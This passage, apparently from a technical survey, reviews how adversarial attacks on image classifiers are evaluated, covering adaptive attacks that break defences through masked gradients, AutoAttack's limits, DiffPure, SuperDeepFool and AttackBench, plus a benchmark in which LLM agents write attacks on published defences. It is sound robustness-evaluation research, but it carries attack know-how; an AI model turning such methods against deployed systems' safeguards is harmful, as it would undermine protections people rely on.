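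| Error-correcting codes, which combine many two-way classifiers, CIFAR-10 | 57% accuracy | Under 5% accuracy | Repeated logarithms made the gradients numerically unstable |
| A detector that compares logits with and without added noise, CIFAR-10 | 71.4% of attacks detected | 0% detected | The attacks did not imitate ordinary images |
| Sparse Fourier transform, which compresses the image first, MNIST | Over 75% accuracy with 55 pixels changed | A median of 14.8 changed pixels was enough | The attacks ignored the compression step |

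Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technique. They read each paper and its code, guessed which component made the original attack fail, and wrote a simple loss function aimed at that component. Designers had often taken an adaptive attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it unchanged on their own. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

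AutoAttack did just as well as a tailored attack on at least one of these defences. Pang and colleagues' loss function trains a network to place each image near a fixed target point for its class. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the network's accuracy to under 0.5% by steering images towards the target points of the wrong classes. AutoAttack, which doesn't use those points, had reduced it to zero.

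AutoAttack cannot test other defences in the group at all. Several of them use a detector to reject suspicious images, and AutoAttack has no loss for fooling the classifier and the detector at the same time.

### Why gradients failed on k-winners-take-all

This defence keeps the k largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. If k is 2 and a layer computes 0.90, 0.50, 0.49 and 0.10, the next layer receives 0.90, 0.50, 0 and 0. If a small change in the image raises the third value to 0.51, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.51 and 0. Many such switches happen at once in a real network, so its output jumps.

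The designers had run PGD for at most 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues ran it for 400 and saw the loss fluctuate without a reliable trend. The attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They also plotted the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score along a random direction. The difference stayed roughly constant for a short distance, jumped, and then stayed roughly constant again. Most of the change happens at these jumps, and the gradient misses it because it measures only the slope between them.

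An exaggerated example in one dimension shows how this defeats an attack. Suppose the correct class leads by 1 at x = 0. The lead grows at a rate of 1 wherever it is smooth, but drops by 0.3 each time x rises past a multiple of 0.1. At x = 0.6 the lead is 1 + 0.6 − 1.8 = −0.2, so the model is wrong. An attack that follows the slope moves left, away from this error, because the slope is +1 at every smooth point. A random start does not help, since the slope is misleading everywhere. An attack can find the right direction by comparing two distant points. The lead is 1.65 at x = −0.25 and 0.65 at x = 0.25, which gives an average slope of −2.

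Tramèr and colleagues therefore ran an attack of 100 steps, estimating the average slope around the current image from 20,000 random perturbations at each step. This attack uses two million perturbations per image, while a full run of AutoAttack uses fewer than 10,000 passes through the network. It reduced accuracy to 0% on an ordinarily trained network and to 0.16% on an adversarially trained one.

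AutoAttack had left 18.5% accuracy on an adversarially trained network with the same defence, partly because it does much less computation. An evaluator who relied on AutoAttack would have concluded that the defence kept some robustness, when it had destroyed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides.

### The warnings AutoAttack gives

In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks to AutoAttack for cases where the standard test may be unsuitable or insufficient. Three of the checks cover nearly the same kinds of model that RobustBench excludes.

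AutoAttack checks for randomness by running the model several times on the same images and comparing the outputs. If they differ, the user should at least switch to the version for randomised defences.

AutoAttack checks for images on which the loss gradient is entirely zero, because Auto-PGD's failure on them isn't evidence that the model is robust.

To detect defences that change at inference time, AutoAttack checks whether a model computes its own gradients while classifying, which is a sign that it runs an optimisation on every image.

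k-winners-take-all meets none of these conditions, because it is deterministic, has non-zero gradients and runs no optimisation. However, Square Attack breaks many images that the gradient-based attacks missed, and AutoAttack flags this too. If all four attacks fail on a network, this warning does not appear.

Gradient masking can also arise in a network made entirely of standard differentiable layers. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* describes strong masking caused by a small convolutional network placed in front of a classifier. The added network had no rounding or compression step, which are the steps usually suspected of causing masking in this kind of defence. The absence of a warning from AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence that a result is sound.

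A warning does not prove that the result is wrong. The same paper used 500 CIFAR-10 images to test ensembles that pick a network at random for each run. Ordinary PGD, which does not average gradients over several runs, overstated their robustness. AutoAttack reduced the ensembles' accuracy to slightly below the average robust accuracy of the individual networks, about what one would expect from a sound attack.

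### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 paper shows how much AutoAttack can overestimate a defence's robustness. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's "Ensemble everything everywhere" gives a network several copies of each image at different resolutions, with random noise added. It then takes logits from each of several layers and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which is meant to stop one fooled layer from determining the prediction.

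Suppose three layers give a picture of a cat these logits, and an attacker has fooled the third:

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 1 |

A plain average gives "dog" the highest score, 8 against 3 for "cat". CrossMax first subtracts each layer's highest logit from that layer's row, which leaves 0, −2 and −6 for layer A, 0, −3 and −3 for B, and −20, 0 and −19 for C. It then subtracts the highest remaining value in each class's column. Finally it gives each class its k-th highest value. With k = 2, "cat" scores 0, "dog" −2 and "truck" −3, so the answer is "cat". (The released code uses k = 3 with more layers.)

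The rule also hides information that an attacker needs. In the example, the score for "cat" stays at exactly 0 under any small change and the score for "dog" depends only on layer A, so the gradient doesn't show how to fool layer B. The gradient can also switch abruptly to another layer when the ranking changes.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' code and found that the loss had many sharp spikes around the images. Holding the random noise fixed removed most of the spikes, and averaging over the noise also smoothed the loss. The team then applied Zimmermann and colleagues' test, which plants adversarial examples, and the original evaluation code found them in only 60% of cases.

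They built their own attack from ordinary PGD, adding one change at a time. The figures are accuracies on 100 test images with a budget of 8/255, averaged over ten runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| The same, run on a copy that averages the logits instead of using CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
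| The same, with gradients averaged over the noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging and a loss based on logits | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from this attack and a second one | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The gap of 51 percentage points on CIFAR-10 is too large to be chance, even with a sample of only 100 images. Removing CrossMax from the copy gave the largest single drop on that dataset. The adversarial examples built on the copy also fooled the real defence, so much of its apparent robustness came from masked gradients.

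The second attack used Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the algorithm AutoAttack runs first. With the simplified copy and 100 averaged gradients per step, it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 16.4%. Auto-PGD's search was strong enough for this defence, but someone first had to work out which part of the network to replace.

The defence's designers had also offered pictures as evidence of robustness. When an attacker changed a blank image without any limit to make the network classify it as a cat, the result looked somewhat like a cat, as often happens with adversarially trained networks. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the perturbations that fooled the network were recognisable too, so recognisable perturbations are not a reliable sign of robustness.

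An adaptive attack can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of the evaluation ran several attacks in a row and measured each perturbation from the previous attack's output instead of the original image. After k attacks, the total perturbation could reach k times the permitted 8/255, and some were ten times too large. Fort discovered the error, and the corrected attack still broke the defence. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the finished images and checking them with a separate program.

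### Purification with diffusion models

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which adds noise to an image, removes it with a diffusion model, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The noise is meant to drown out the adversarial perturbation so that the diffusion model can restore a clean image. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that DiffPure's original CIFAR-10 result, 70.64% robust accuracy, came from a version of AutoAttack adapted to estimate gradients through the purifier. That accuracy was well above that of the best adversarially trained networks of the time.

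DiffPure is hard to attack because its noise makes its answers random and because computing an exact gradient through its dozens of denoising steps takes a great deal of memory. Its designers approximated the gradient instead. To rule out gradient masking, they separately ran Square Attack, which succeeded less often than the gradient-based evaluation.

Square Attack's failure on DiffPure is weak evidence about whether the gradients were good. Noise in a random model's score makes it hard for a random search to identify changes that help, and Square Attack had done badly in Croce and Hein's tests of randomised defences.

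Later attacks within the same 8/255 budget lowered the figure considerably:

- *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with gradients averaged over the noise succeeded more often than AutoAttack on diffusion purifiers.
- *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced accuracy from 70.64% to 46.88% with one classifier and from 71.29% to 45.31% with a larger one.
- *ADBM* (2024) reached 45.83% on 512 images, against 71.29% as first reported and 51.13% under the best practice of 2023.

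The last two attacks came from separate projects and measured robust accuracies within about a point of each other. Roughly 25 points of the original robust accuracy were therefore due to the evaluation. The remaining 46% is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

AutoAttack can mislead partly because it checks each altered image with a single run of the model. Liu and colleagues changed the code to run the model 20 times and keep the altered image with the lowest accuracy, which raised the attack's success rate by up to 10 points.

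The shortcut that broke PixelDefend in 2018, computing gradients as if the purifier returned its input unchanged, does not solve the problem either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) compared purifiers on clean images and found that blurring and compression leave the images nearly unchanged, while diffusion models alter them substantially. The shortcut is therefore a fair approximation for blurring and compression, but the gradients it gives for a diffusion model do not match what the purifier does. An attacker who used it on DiffPure, which purifies images with a diffusion model, would conclude that the defense was robust.

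Kassis and colleagues' more recent attack, DiffBreak, changes broad, smooth patterns in the image and limits the change with a measure of how similar two pictures look to people. *TARO* (2026) reports that the attack left DiffPure with 0.0% accuracy. This is a serious weakness for anyone using DiffPure in practice, but the perturbations do not stay within the ℓ∞ limit, so the result does not refute a claim about robustness at 8/255.

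### Attempts to automate adaptive attacks

A fixed program can't do what Tramèr and colleagues did, because it applies the same attacks to every defence, but a program that adapts its attacks might. In 2021, researchers built one that automatically searches for a suitable attack on each defence, and tested it on 24 defences. On 10 of them, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the rest it was about as strong or stronger. The researchers still thought automatic methods couldn't produce truly new attacks. But Tramèr and colleagues hadn't needed new techniques, so a good search through known ones can do part of what they said could not be automated.

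Large language models can go further, because they can read a defence's code and write an attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) built *AutoAdvExBench* to test this ability. They filtered 612,495 research papers down to 211 diverse defences with public code. Most of the code still would not run after a few hours of work, which left 51 implementations from 46 papers. They added 24 simplified defences from a course on breaking defences.

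An AI agent receives the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The agent works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, attack it with the fast gradient sign method, and extend that attack to PGD. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code in that version of the study, the agent completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 real defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11.

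The agent failed most often at the first stage, where it could not run 20 of the defences in the required form. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not have. These are software problems and have little to do with inventing attacks. At the final stage, though, the agent met the problem that Tramèr and colleagues describe. It never worked out how to fix masked gradients, and giving it a published paper that explained how to break the defence did not help much.

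Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) reported higher scores in the conference version that July. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and all the agents together broke 37%. Together they broke 87% of the simplified defences, so they could often carry out a standard attack when the code was clean.

A perfect score may be impossible, because some of the 51 defences may be sound. For instance, Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network keeps just over half of its accuracy under AutoAttack, and such a network would rightly count as unbroken under the benchmark's rule. The scores also date from mid-2025, so they are a poor guide to what later agents can do.

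The evidence from 2026 concerns attacks on language models, a neighbouring field. AI agents that repeatedly rewrote and tested attack code produced methods that beat earlier automated ones. On one defended model, their best attack succeeded every time, compared with 82% of the time for the best earlier automated method. The agents mostly adjusted and recombined known techniques and rarely produced new ideas.

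The 2020 claim still holds for fixed tests, and the case of "Ensemble everything everywhere" supports it. It now looks too strong as a claim about automation in general, because breaking a typical defence takes careful diagnosis and known tools, and AI agents have begun to do parts of that work.

### Are the perturbations too easy to detect?

All the cases so far concern results that are too favourable to a defence. In 2021, Lorenz and colleagues argued in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that low robust accuracy under AutoAttack instead exaggerates the practical danger, because at 8/255 the attack changes images so heavily that a simple detector can catch nearly all of them.

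Their detector uses a Fourier transform, which breaks an image down into wave patterns ranging from coarse to fine. Adversarial perturbations change the strengths of these patterns in a distinctive way. They trained a random forest, a classifier built from many decision trees, to separate altered images from ordinary ones. They then multiplied each attack's success rate by the share of its images that the detector missed.

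| Attack on an undefended network | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 0% | 11.00% | 4.33% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 42.67% | 48.33% | 46.00% |
| DeepFool | 53.33% | 53.00% | 48.33% |

At the higher resolution, AutoAttack's perturbations became easier to detect but no less effective at fooling the undefended networks. Every attack in this table fooled those networks on 100% of the images. One likely reason for the easier detection is that an ℓ∞ budget applies to each pixel value separately, so an image with four times as many pixels contains four times as many altered values, which gives the detector more evidence.

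DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack stop close to the decision boundary, so they change images much less than AutoAttack does, and the detector could hardly tell their images from unaltered ones. Lorenz and colleagues also reran AutoAttack with a range of other budgets, and it remained easier to detect than these two attacks.

The detector also makes mistakes on unaltered images. If the CIFAR-10 test contained equal numbers of altered and unaltered images, the published scores imply that the random forest flagged about one in thirteen of the unaltered ones. Rejecting that many would be a significant drawback in practice.

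The main objection is that none of the attacks tried to evade the detector. Tramèr and colleagues' attack on the noise-based detector shows what can happen when an attacker does. That detector measures how much, on average, adding noise to an image shrinks the predicted class's lead over its rivals. With invented numbers, an ordinary photograph might lead by 8 without noise and 7 with it, a fall of 1. PGD keeps altering the image after the classifier's answer has changed, so its image might lead by 30 without noise and 15 with it, a fall of 15. Carlini and Wagner's attack stops at the boundary, so its image might lead by 0.1 without noise and trail by 4 with it, a fall of 4.1. A detector that rejects falls of more than 2 would catch both attacks.

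Tramèr and colleagues instead altered the original image until its logits matched those of an ordinary image from another class, so its top class led the others by about as much as in an ordinary image. The detector caught only 17% of these images, or 10% when it used ten kinds of noise. When the attack also matched the average logits under noise, it fooled the classifier every time and the detector caught none of the images, within the same 8/255 budget.

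So a detector's success against AutoAttack does not show that perturbations of this size are detectable in general. But this evidence is indirect, because the two detectors are different and evading a Fourier detector would need its own attack. Tramèr and colleagues also used a normally trained classifier. They leave open how well the detector would do on adversarially trained networks, where matching another image's logits is harder.

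A classifier with a detector is also a different defence from the classifier alone. RobustBench ranks models that must classify every image, and it does not measure how many attacks a separate filter would stop. Lorenz and colleagues' result is useful to someone who expects careless attackers, and it is a good reason to be cautious about applying CIFAR-10 results to larger photographs. However, it is only weak evidence against AutoAttack's measurement of worst-case robustness.

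### Models without any defence

AutoAttack is also a poor tool for comparing models that have not been adversarially trained. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 ImageNet models on nine qualities, including accuracy, robustness and fairness between classes. AutoAttack reduced nearly every model without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. The average robustness score was 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03. An adversarially trained model with a score of 0.65 is about twenty standard deviations above that average, so it dominated any overall ranking that combined the nine qualities.

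Hesse and colleagues preferred to combine accuracy under the fast gradient sign method and PGD, divided by accuracy on unaltered images. The resulting scores averaged 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.11, which leaves more room for differences between models. This measure and AutoAttack ranked the models only moderately alike, with a correlation of 0.64, though Hesse and colleagues concede that almost none of their broader conclusions would change under AutoAttack.

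Their own results suggest that the extra differences come partly from using weaker attacks. On the combined measure, models trained normally for 600 epochs scored 0.47, close to the 0.52 of adversarially trained models. Under AutoAttack, the same two groups scored 0.05 and 0.68. The long training had apparently made the models harder for simple attacks to fool without making them much more robust. The two tests also seem to have used different budgets, since a stronger attack should lower the score, but the adversarially trained models scored higher under AutoAttack.

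If nearly all the undefended models fail at a given budget, an evaluator can accurately conclude that none of them is robust at that budget. The models may still differ in the size of perturbation they can withstand. The evaluator can look for those differences by running AutoAttack with smaller budgets or using a minimum-norm attack.

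## How close attacks come to the true smallest perturbation, 2016 to 2026

A minimum-norm attack can distinguish between undefended models that all fail at a fixed budget, but only if the distances it finds are close to the true ones. By 2016, Carlini and Wagner's slower attack had found much smaller perturbations than DeepFool, which gave reason to doubt DeepFool's distances. But that comparison does not measure how far either attack is from the true minimum.

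### Two properties of a true minimum

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, including DeepFool's first author, found a way to check a perturbation without knowing the true minimum. The smallest ℓ2 perturbation must end exactly on the decision boundary and meet it at a right angle.

In a test of where DeepFool's perturbations end, the perturbations for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 network were shrunk step by step. If a perturbation ends on the decision boundary, even a slight reduction should restore the original prediction. The share of images that fooled the network fell sharply only after the perturbations had been shortened by about a tenth. DeepFool multiplies its final perturbation by 1.02, which explains a small part of this excess length. The rest probably comes from stopping at the first misclassified point.

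They checked the angle by measuring the cosine between each perturbation and the direction perpendicular to the boundary. A true minimum has a cosine of 1. DeepFool's cosine was 0.89 on the small LeNet, but 0.21 on a WideResNet-28-10 and 0.14 on the ResNet-18. The ResNet-18 figure corresponds to an angle of about 82 degrees from perpendicular, so the perturbation runs almost parallel to the boundary where it crosses.

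If the boundary were flat, a perturbation with a cosine of 0.21 would be almost five times as long as necessary. On the WideResNet, however, DeepFool's measured perturbations are at most about three times as long as the best attack's. The cosine describes the boundary's direction at only one point, so it is stronger evidence that DeepFool misses the minimum than of the size of the miss.

### SuperDeepFool's projection step

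SuperDeepFool corrects the angle with one extra step. It first runs DeepFool until the network's answer changes. At the point x that DeepFool reaches, it computes w, the gradient of the new class's logit minus that of the original class's. It then moves to

x_new = x₀ + ( (x − x₀)·w / ‖w‖² ) w

where x₀ is the original image. This keeps the part of the perturbation that points along w and discards the rest, so the perturbation can only get shorter. The shorter perturbation may no longer change the answer, in which case the algorithm runs DeepFool again from the new point and projects again. It stops when the network is still wrong after a projection. A search along the straight line back to the original image then removes any remaining overshoot.

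The function f(x, y) = 1 − xy shows the effect. From (1, 0), DeepFool goes to (1, 1), at a distance of 1, although the nearest boundary point is 0.82 away. The gradient at (1, 1) lies along the diagonal, so projecting the perturbation (0, 1) onto it gives (0.5, 0.5). The resulting point, (1.5, 0.5), is slightly short of the boundary. Another DeepFool step moves it to (1.55, 0.65), which is 0.85 from the start. One more projection and DeepFool step reduce the distance to 0.82.

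The researchers also tried projecting more often. On a small CIFAR-10 network, projecting after every DeepFool step gave a median perturbation of 0.13, compared with 0.10 when DeepFool ran to the boundary before projecting and 0.15 for DeepFool alone. They suspect that frequent projections undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

The next table gives the median ℓ2 size of the perturbations on larger networks, with the average number of gradient computations per image in brackets.

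| Attack | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Adversarially trained ResNet-50, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.26 (14) | 0.31 (23) | 1.36 (34) |
| SuperDeepFool | 0.09 (25) | 0.09 (37) | 0.80 (49) |
| FAB | 0.11 (100) | 0.10 (900) | 0.81 (900) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.12 (90,000) | 0.21 (82,667) | 1.17 (52,000) |

On CIFAR-10, SuperDeepFool's median perturbation is about a third as long as DeepFool's, and SuperDeepFool uses less than twice as many gradient computations. FAB's results are close to SuperDeepFool's on all three networks, so the improvement is unlikely to be an artefact of one program.

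The size of DeepFool's error is less certain than the table suggests. In another test on a WideResNet-28-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues report perturbation lengths of 0.19 for DeepFool and 0.10 for SuperDeepFool without the final line search, and 0.16 and 0.09 with it. Together with the table, these results put DeepFool's perturbations on this design at about 1.8 to 2.9 times the length of SuperDeepFool's. Most of the excess comes from perturbing in the wrong direction, since the line search removes only about a sixth of DeepFool's length.

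SuperDeepFool also gives an upper bound on the smallest perturbation. Its convergence proofs cover the DeepFool step and the projection separately, but not the two combined. On an MNIST network trained for certified robustness, another attack found a median perturbation of 1.26, compared with 1.37 for SuperDeepFool and 5.31 for DeepFool. SuperDeepFool also needs informative gradients, so gradient masking can defeat it.

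Because SuperDeepFool is fast, the researchers tried it inside AutoAttack in place of Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss. On six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, this reduced gradient computations by 23% to 65%. The measured robust accuracy was the same or lower on five networks and 0.8 points higher on the sixth, meaning the modified test was weaker there. Running SuperDeepFool before all four original attacks avoids this weakening and still made the test up to twice as fast.

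They also used it for adversarial training and tested the resulting network with an unrelated attack, a test missing from the 2015 DeepFool experiments. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the network kept 38.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while a network trained on examples from DDN, another minimum-norm attack, kept 29.6%. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, the difference was only 0.6 points.

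### An error that varies from model to model

Tests with a line search show that DeepFool overestimates some distances by a larger factor than others, so it may rank models incorrectly. The ℓ2 perturbation sizes below are for one ordinary and three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool | FAB | DeepFool relative to SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 1.8 |
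| Adversarial training, A | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Adversarial training, B | 1.40 | 0.91 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
| Adversarial training, C | 1.13 | 1.04 | 1.07 | 1.1 |

Network B appears clearly more robust than network C when measured with DeepFool, but less robust when measured with any of the other five attacks in the comparison, including SuperDeepFool and FAB. DeepFool's error on B is larger than the real difference between the two networks.

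DeepFool can also exaggerate the effect of a design choice. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with and without max-pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest value in each small block. Pooling raised the median distance measured with DeepFool by 125%, from 0.40 to 0.90. Measured with SuperDeepFool, a stronger attack, the increase was about 30%, from 0.16 to 0.21. Pooling did help, since accuracy under AutoAttack at a small budget of 2/255 rose from 1.1% to 17.2%. In 2015, DeepFool's designers had shown that the fast gradient sign method gave a similarly misleading measure of the effect of a change in training.

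### AttackBench

Papers that propose attacks usually choose their own models, settings and number of iterations, which makes their comparisons hard to combine. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of about 20 attacks under common rules. Its 815 experiments used five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, mostly with the attacks' default settings. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. The benchmark records the closest adversarial example the attack finds, even if the attack's own code returns a worse one. For attacks with a fixed perturbation budget, such as Auto-PGD, it searches for the smallest budget at which they succeed.

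The true minimum is unknown, so the researchers replace it with the smallest distance that any of the attacks found for each image. They then compare two curves of robust accuracy against the budget, one for the attack being tested and one for these best distances. Let ρ be the accuracy without an attack, ε₀ the smallest budget at which the best distances bring accuracy to zero, and A the area under a curve between 0 and ε₀. The attack's optimality is

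(ρ·ε₀ − A_attack) / (ρ·ε₀ − A_best)

An attack that matches the best distance on every image scores 100%, and one that finds nothing within ε₀ scores 0%.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly and the best distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, so ε₀ is 0.4. An attack finds 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. The area under each curve is the average distance, with any distance above ε₀ counted as ε₀. The averages are 0.25 for the best distances and 0.30 for the attack, so the optimality is (0.4 − 0.30)/(0.4 − 0.25), or 67%.

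The score does not translate directly into an error in distance. In this example, the attack's average distance is 40% too long. If we add a fifth image on which both distances are 2, ε₀ rises to 2 and the optimality to 94%, even though the attack's errors on the other four images are unchanged. The scores are therefore best for comparing attacks on the same model.

Averaged over the five CIFAR-10 networks, DeepFool scored 32% or 41% in the ℓ2 norm, depending on the library, and 47% in the ℓ∞ norm. The best ℓ2 attack, DDN, which adjusts the direction and length of a perturbation separately, scored about 93%. The best ℓ∞ attack, the targeted version of Auto-PGD, scored about 98%.

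| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool (Foolbox library) | FAB (original code) | DDN (Foolbox library) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 67.2% | 96.8% | 98.0% |
| Trained for certified robustness | 57.6% | 84.1% | 88.7% |
| Confidence-calibrated adversarial training | 27.1% | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.9% | 1.4% | 83.2% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 50.0% | 93.6% | 96.6% |

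FAB uses the same linear approximation as DeepFool but scores far higher on four of the five networks, probably because its search is longer and is pulled towards the original image. The approximation therefore cannot be the main reason DeepFool scores lower on those networks. On k-winners-take-all, both attacks fail because the gradients are misleading.

DeepFool's low scores also reflect how little computation it uses. Its designers' code needed 3 to 7 forward and 19 to 51 backward passes per image, at most 3% of the passes allowed, while DDN used nearly all of them. DeepFool may still be a reasonable choice for someone who has to process millions of images.

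### The same attack in different libraries

On the undefended network, DeepFool's original code and the version in Foolbox both scored 67.2%. The version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), another public library, scored 47.9%, although it used all 2,000 allowed passes. It also found an adversarial example for only 78% of the images, compared with 96% for the original code. The ART version would therefore overestimate robustness by more and take longer to run.

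Auto-PGD varied even more. In a test with the ℓ1 norm on CIFAR-10, the original code scored 90.9% and ART's version 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to ART's default of starting the attack from five random points instead of one, which uses up its passes before the benchmark can try smaller budgets. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 36.2% in the ℓ2 norm and 39.1% in the ℓ∞ norm, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. AdvLib's version uses the DLR loss by default, while the original uses cross-entropy.

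Some programs did not finish. The DeepFool function in the TorchAttacks library, for example, crashes on a batch of images if one label equals the number of classes.

In a follow-up, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) summarise the same experiments and discuss what they mean for official testing. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, but a better attack could easily fool a model certified with a faulty one. They advise testers to check an attack's code before relying on it, and maintain an online ranking to which others can add new attacks.

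No attack in the benchmark scored 100% on average, so even the best one misses some close adversarial examples. Scionis and colleagues therefore combine several minimum-norm attacks. They also guide an attack's search toward a chosen class, but accept any misclassification found on the way.

### Comparison with exact distances

AttackBench compares attacks with each other, so an error they all share would go unnoticed. Detecting such an error requires the exact size of the smallest perturbation, which is hard to compute. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (Marro and Lombardi, 2023) proves that deciding whether a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero, has an adversarial example within a given ℓ∞ budget is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-complete problem in time that grows only polynomially with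 the problem's size.

The proof turns any logical formula into a ReLU network whose answer changes exactly when the formula is true. An attack that never missed an adversarial example could then find true-or-false values that satisfy the formula, which is an NP-complete problem. The theorem concerns the worst case, and a network trained on photographs may be easier to analyse than one built to encode a difficult formula.

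Marro and Lombardi also proved that finding weights that make a network robust, even around one image, belongs to a class of problems that most theorists believe to be harder still. The weights must withstand every perturbation, whereas an attacker needs only one that works. Published defences often fail, mostly because of mistakes that their designers could have avoided, but Marro and Lombardi plausibly suggest that this difficulty is another reason.

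For small networks, the smallest perturbation can be computed exactly. Marro and Lombardi used MIPVerify, a program that turns the network into a system of constraints and solves for the nearest adversarial example. They ran it on about 2,250 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, with nine networks per dataset. They compared the exact ℓ∞ distances with the smallest distance found by a pool of seven attacks, one of which only adds random noise. The computation took about 45,000 processor-core hours.

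The pool overestimated the true distance by 2% to 5% on average, depending on the dataset and the attacks' settings. On the worst network, the average error was just under 10%. On CIFAR-10, the error was below one brightness step (1/255) for about 98% of images. The table shows how some of the attacks performed individually with the more thorough settings.

| Attack | Average overestimate, MNIST | Average overestimate, CIFAR-10 |
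|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 6.1% |
| PGD | 11.0% | 19.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 17.5% | 10.7% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 44.4% | 31.8% |
| All seven together | 4.1% | 2.2% |

DeepFool was the most accurate single attack on CIFAR-10. Removing it from the pool raised the error from 2.2% to 4.0%, more than removing any other attack did.

The 6% error is much smaller than the error on a WideResNet, where perturbations were two or three times too long. Part of the difference comes from Marro and Lombardi's changes to DeepFool. They made it return the closest adversarial example it found and lengthened the final perturbation by only 0.001% instead of 2%. They also measured ℓ∞ distances, while the SuperDeepFool comparison used ℓ2.

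The size of the networks probably matters more. The smallest perturbation can be computed exactly only on small models, and the ones tested had one or two hidden layers and between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters, while a WideResNet has millions. A small ReLU network is made of relatively few linear pieces, so a linear approximation stays accurate over a longer distance. DeepFool's cosine of 0.89 on LeNet and 0.14 on ResNet-18 fits this explanation.

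The exact solver also did not finish on 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images, and Marro and Lombardi left these out. If the images that are hard for the solver are also hard for the attacks, the averages make the attacks look more accurate than they are. The result is strong evidence that a pool of attacks comes close to the true smallest perturbation on small networks without masked gradients, but it cannot establish this for large networks, where nobody can compute the exact distances.

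### Uses that need only an altered image

Marro and Lombardi point out that a predictable error does little harm. If an attack always overestimated the distance by 10%, users could correct for it, and the attack would be almost as useful as an exact one. DeepFool's error on large networks is less predictable, so its usefulness depends on whether a researcher needs the length of the perturbation or, as in some applications, only the altered image.

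A universal perturbation is a single pattern that makes a model misclassify most images when added to them. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025), the first method for making such patterns used DeepFool to find a change that pushes each image in a set across a boundary. The method adds each change to the common pattern, then projects the pattern back into an ℓ∞ budget.

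The researcher then counts how many images the finished pattern fools, and this count does not depend on DeepFool's distances. But DeepFool's overlong steps may produce a weaker pattern, which would understate the model's vulnerability. A later method replaced DeepFool with PGD and made stronger patterns. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, instead vary the model and the data while optimising the pattern, so that it works on more models and images.

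DeepFool can also help repair adversarial examples. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes attacking an image again after a detector has flagged it. If the original attack pushed a picture of a cat just across the boundary into "dog", the nearest boundary probably leads back to "cat". DeepFool only has to move the image into the right neighbouring class, so its step may work even if it is twice as long as necessary. This reasoning is weaker for attacks like PGD, which can carry an image far past the boundary and closer to a third class.

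*Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (2025) uses DeepFool to push data points towards the decision boundary and distort memorization scores. These scores estimate how much a model's answer on an example depends on having seen that example in training. This version of DeepFool uses class probabilities instead of logits, which can produce very poor steps when the model is confident, but researchers can still measure the change in the scores directly.

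### Ranking images by their margin

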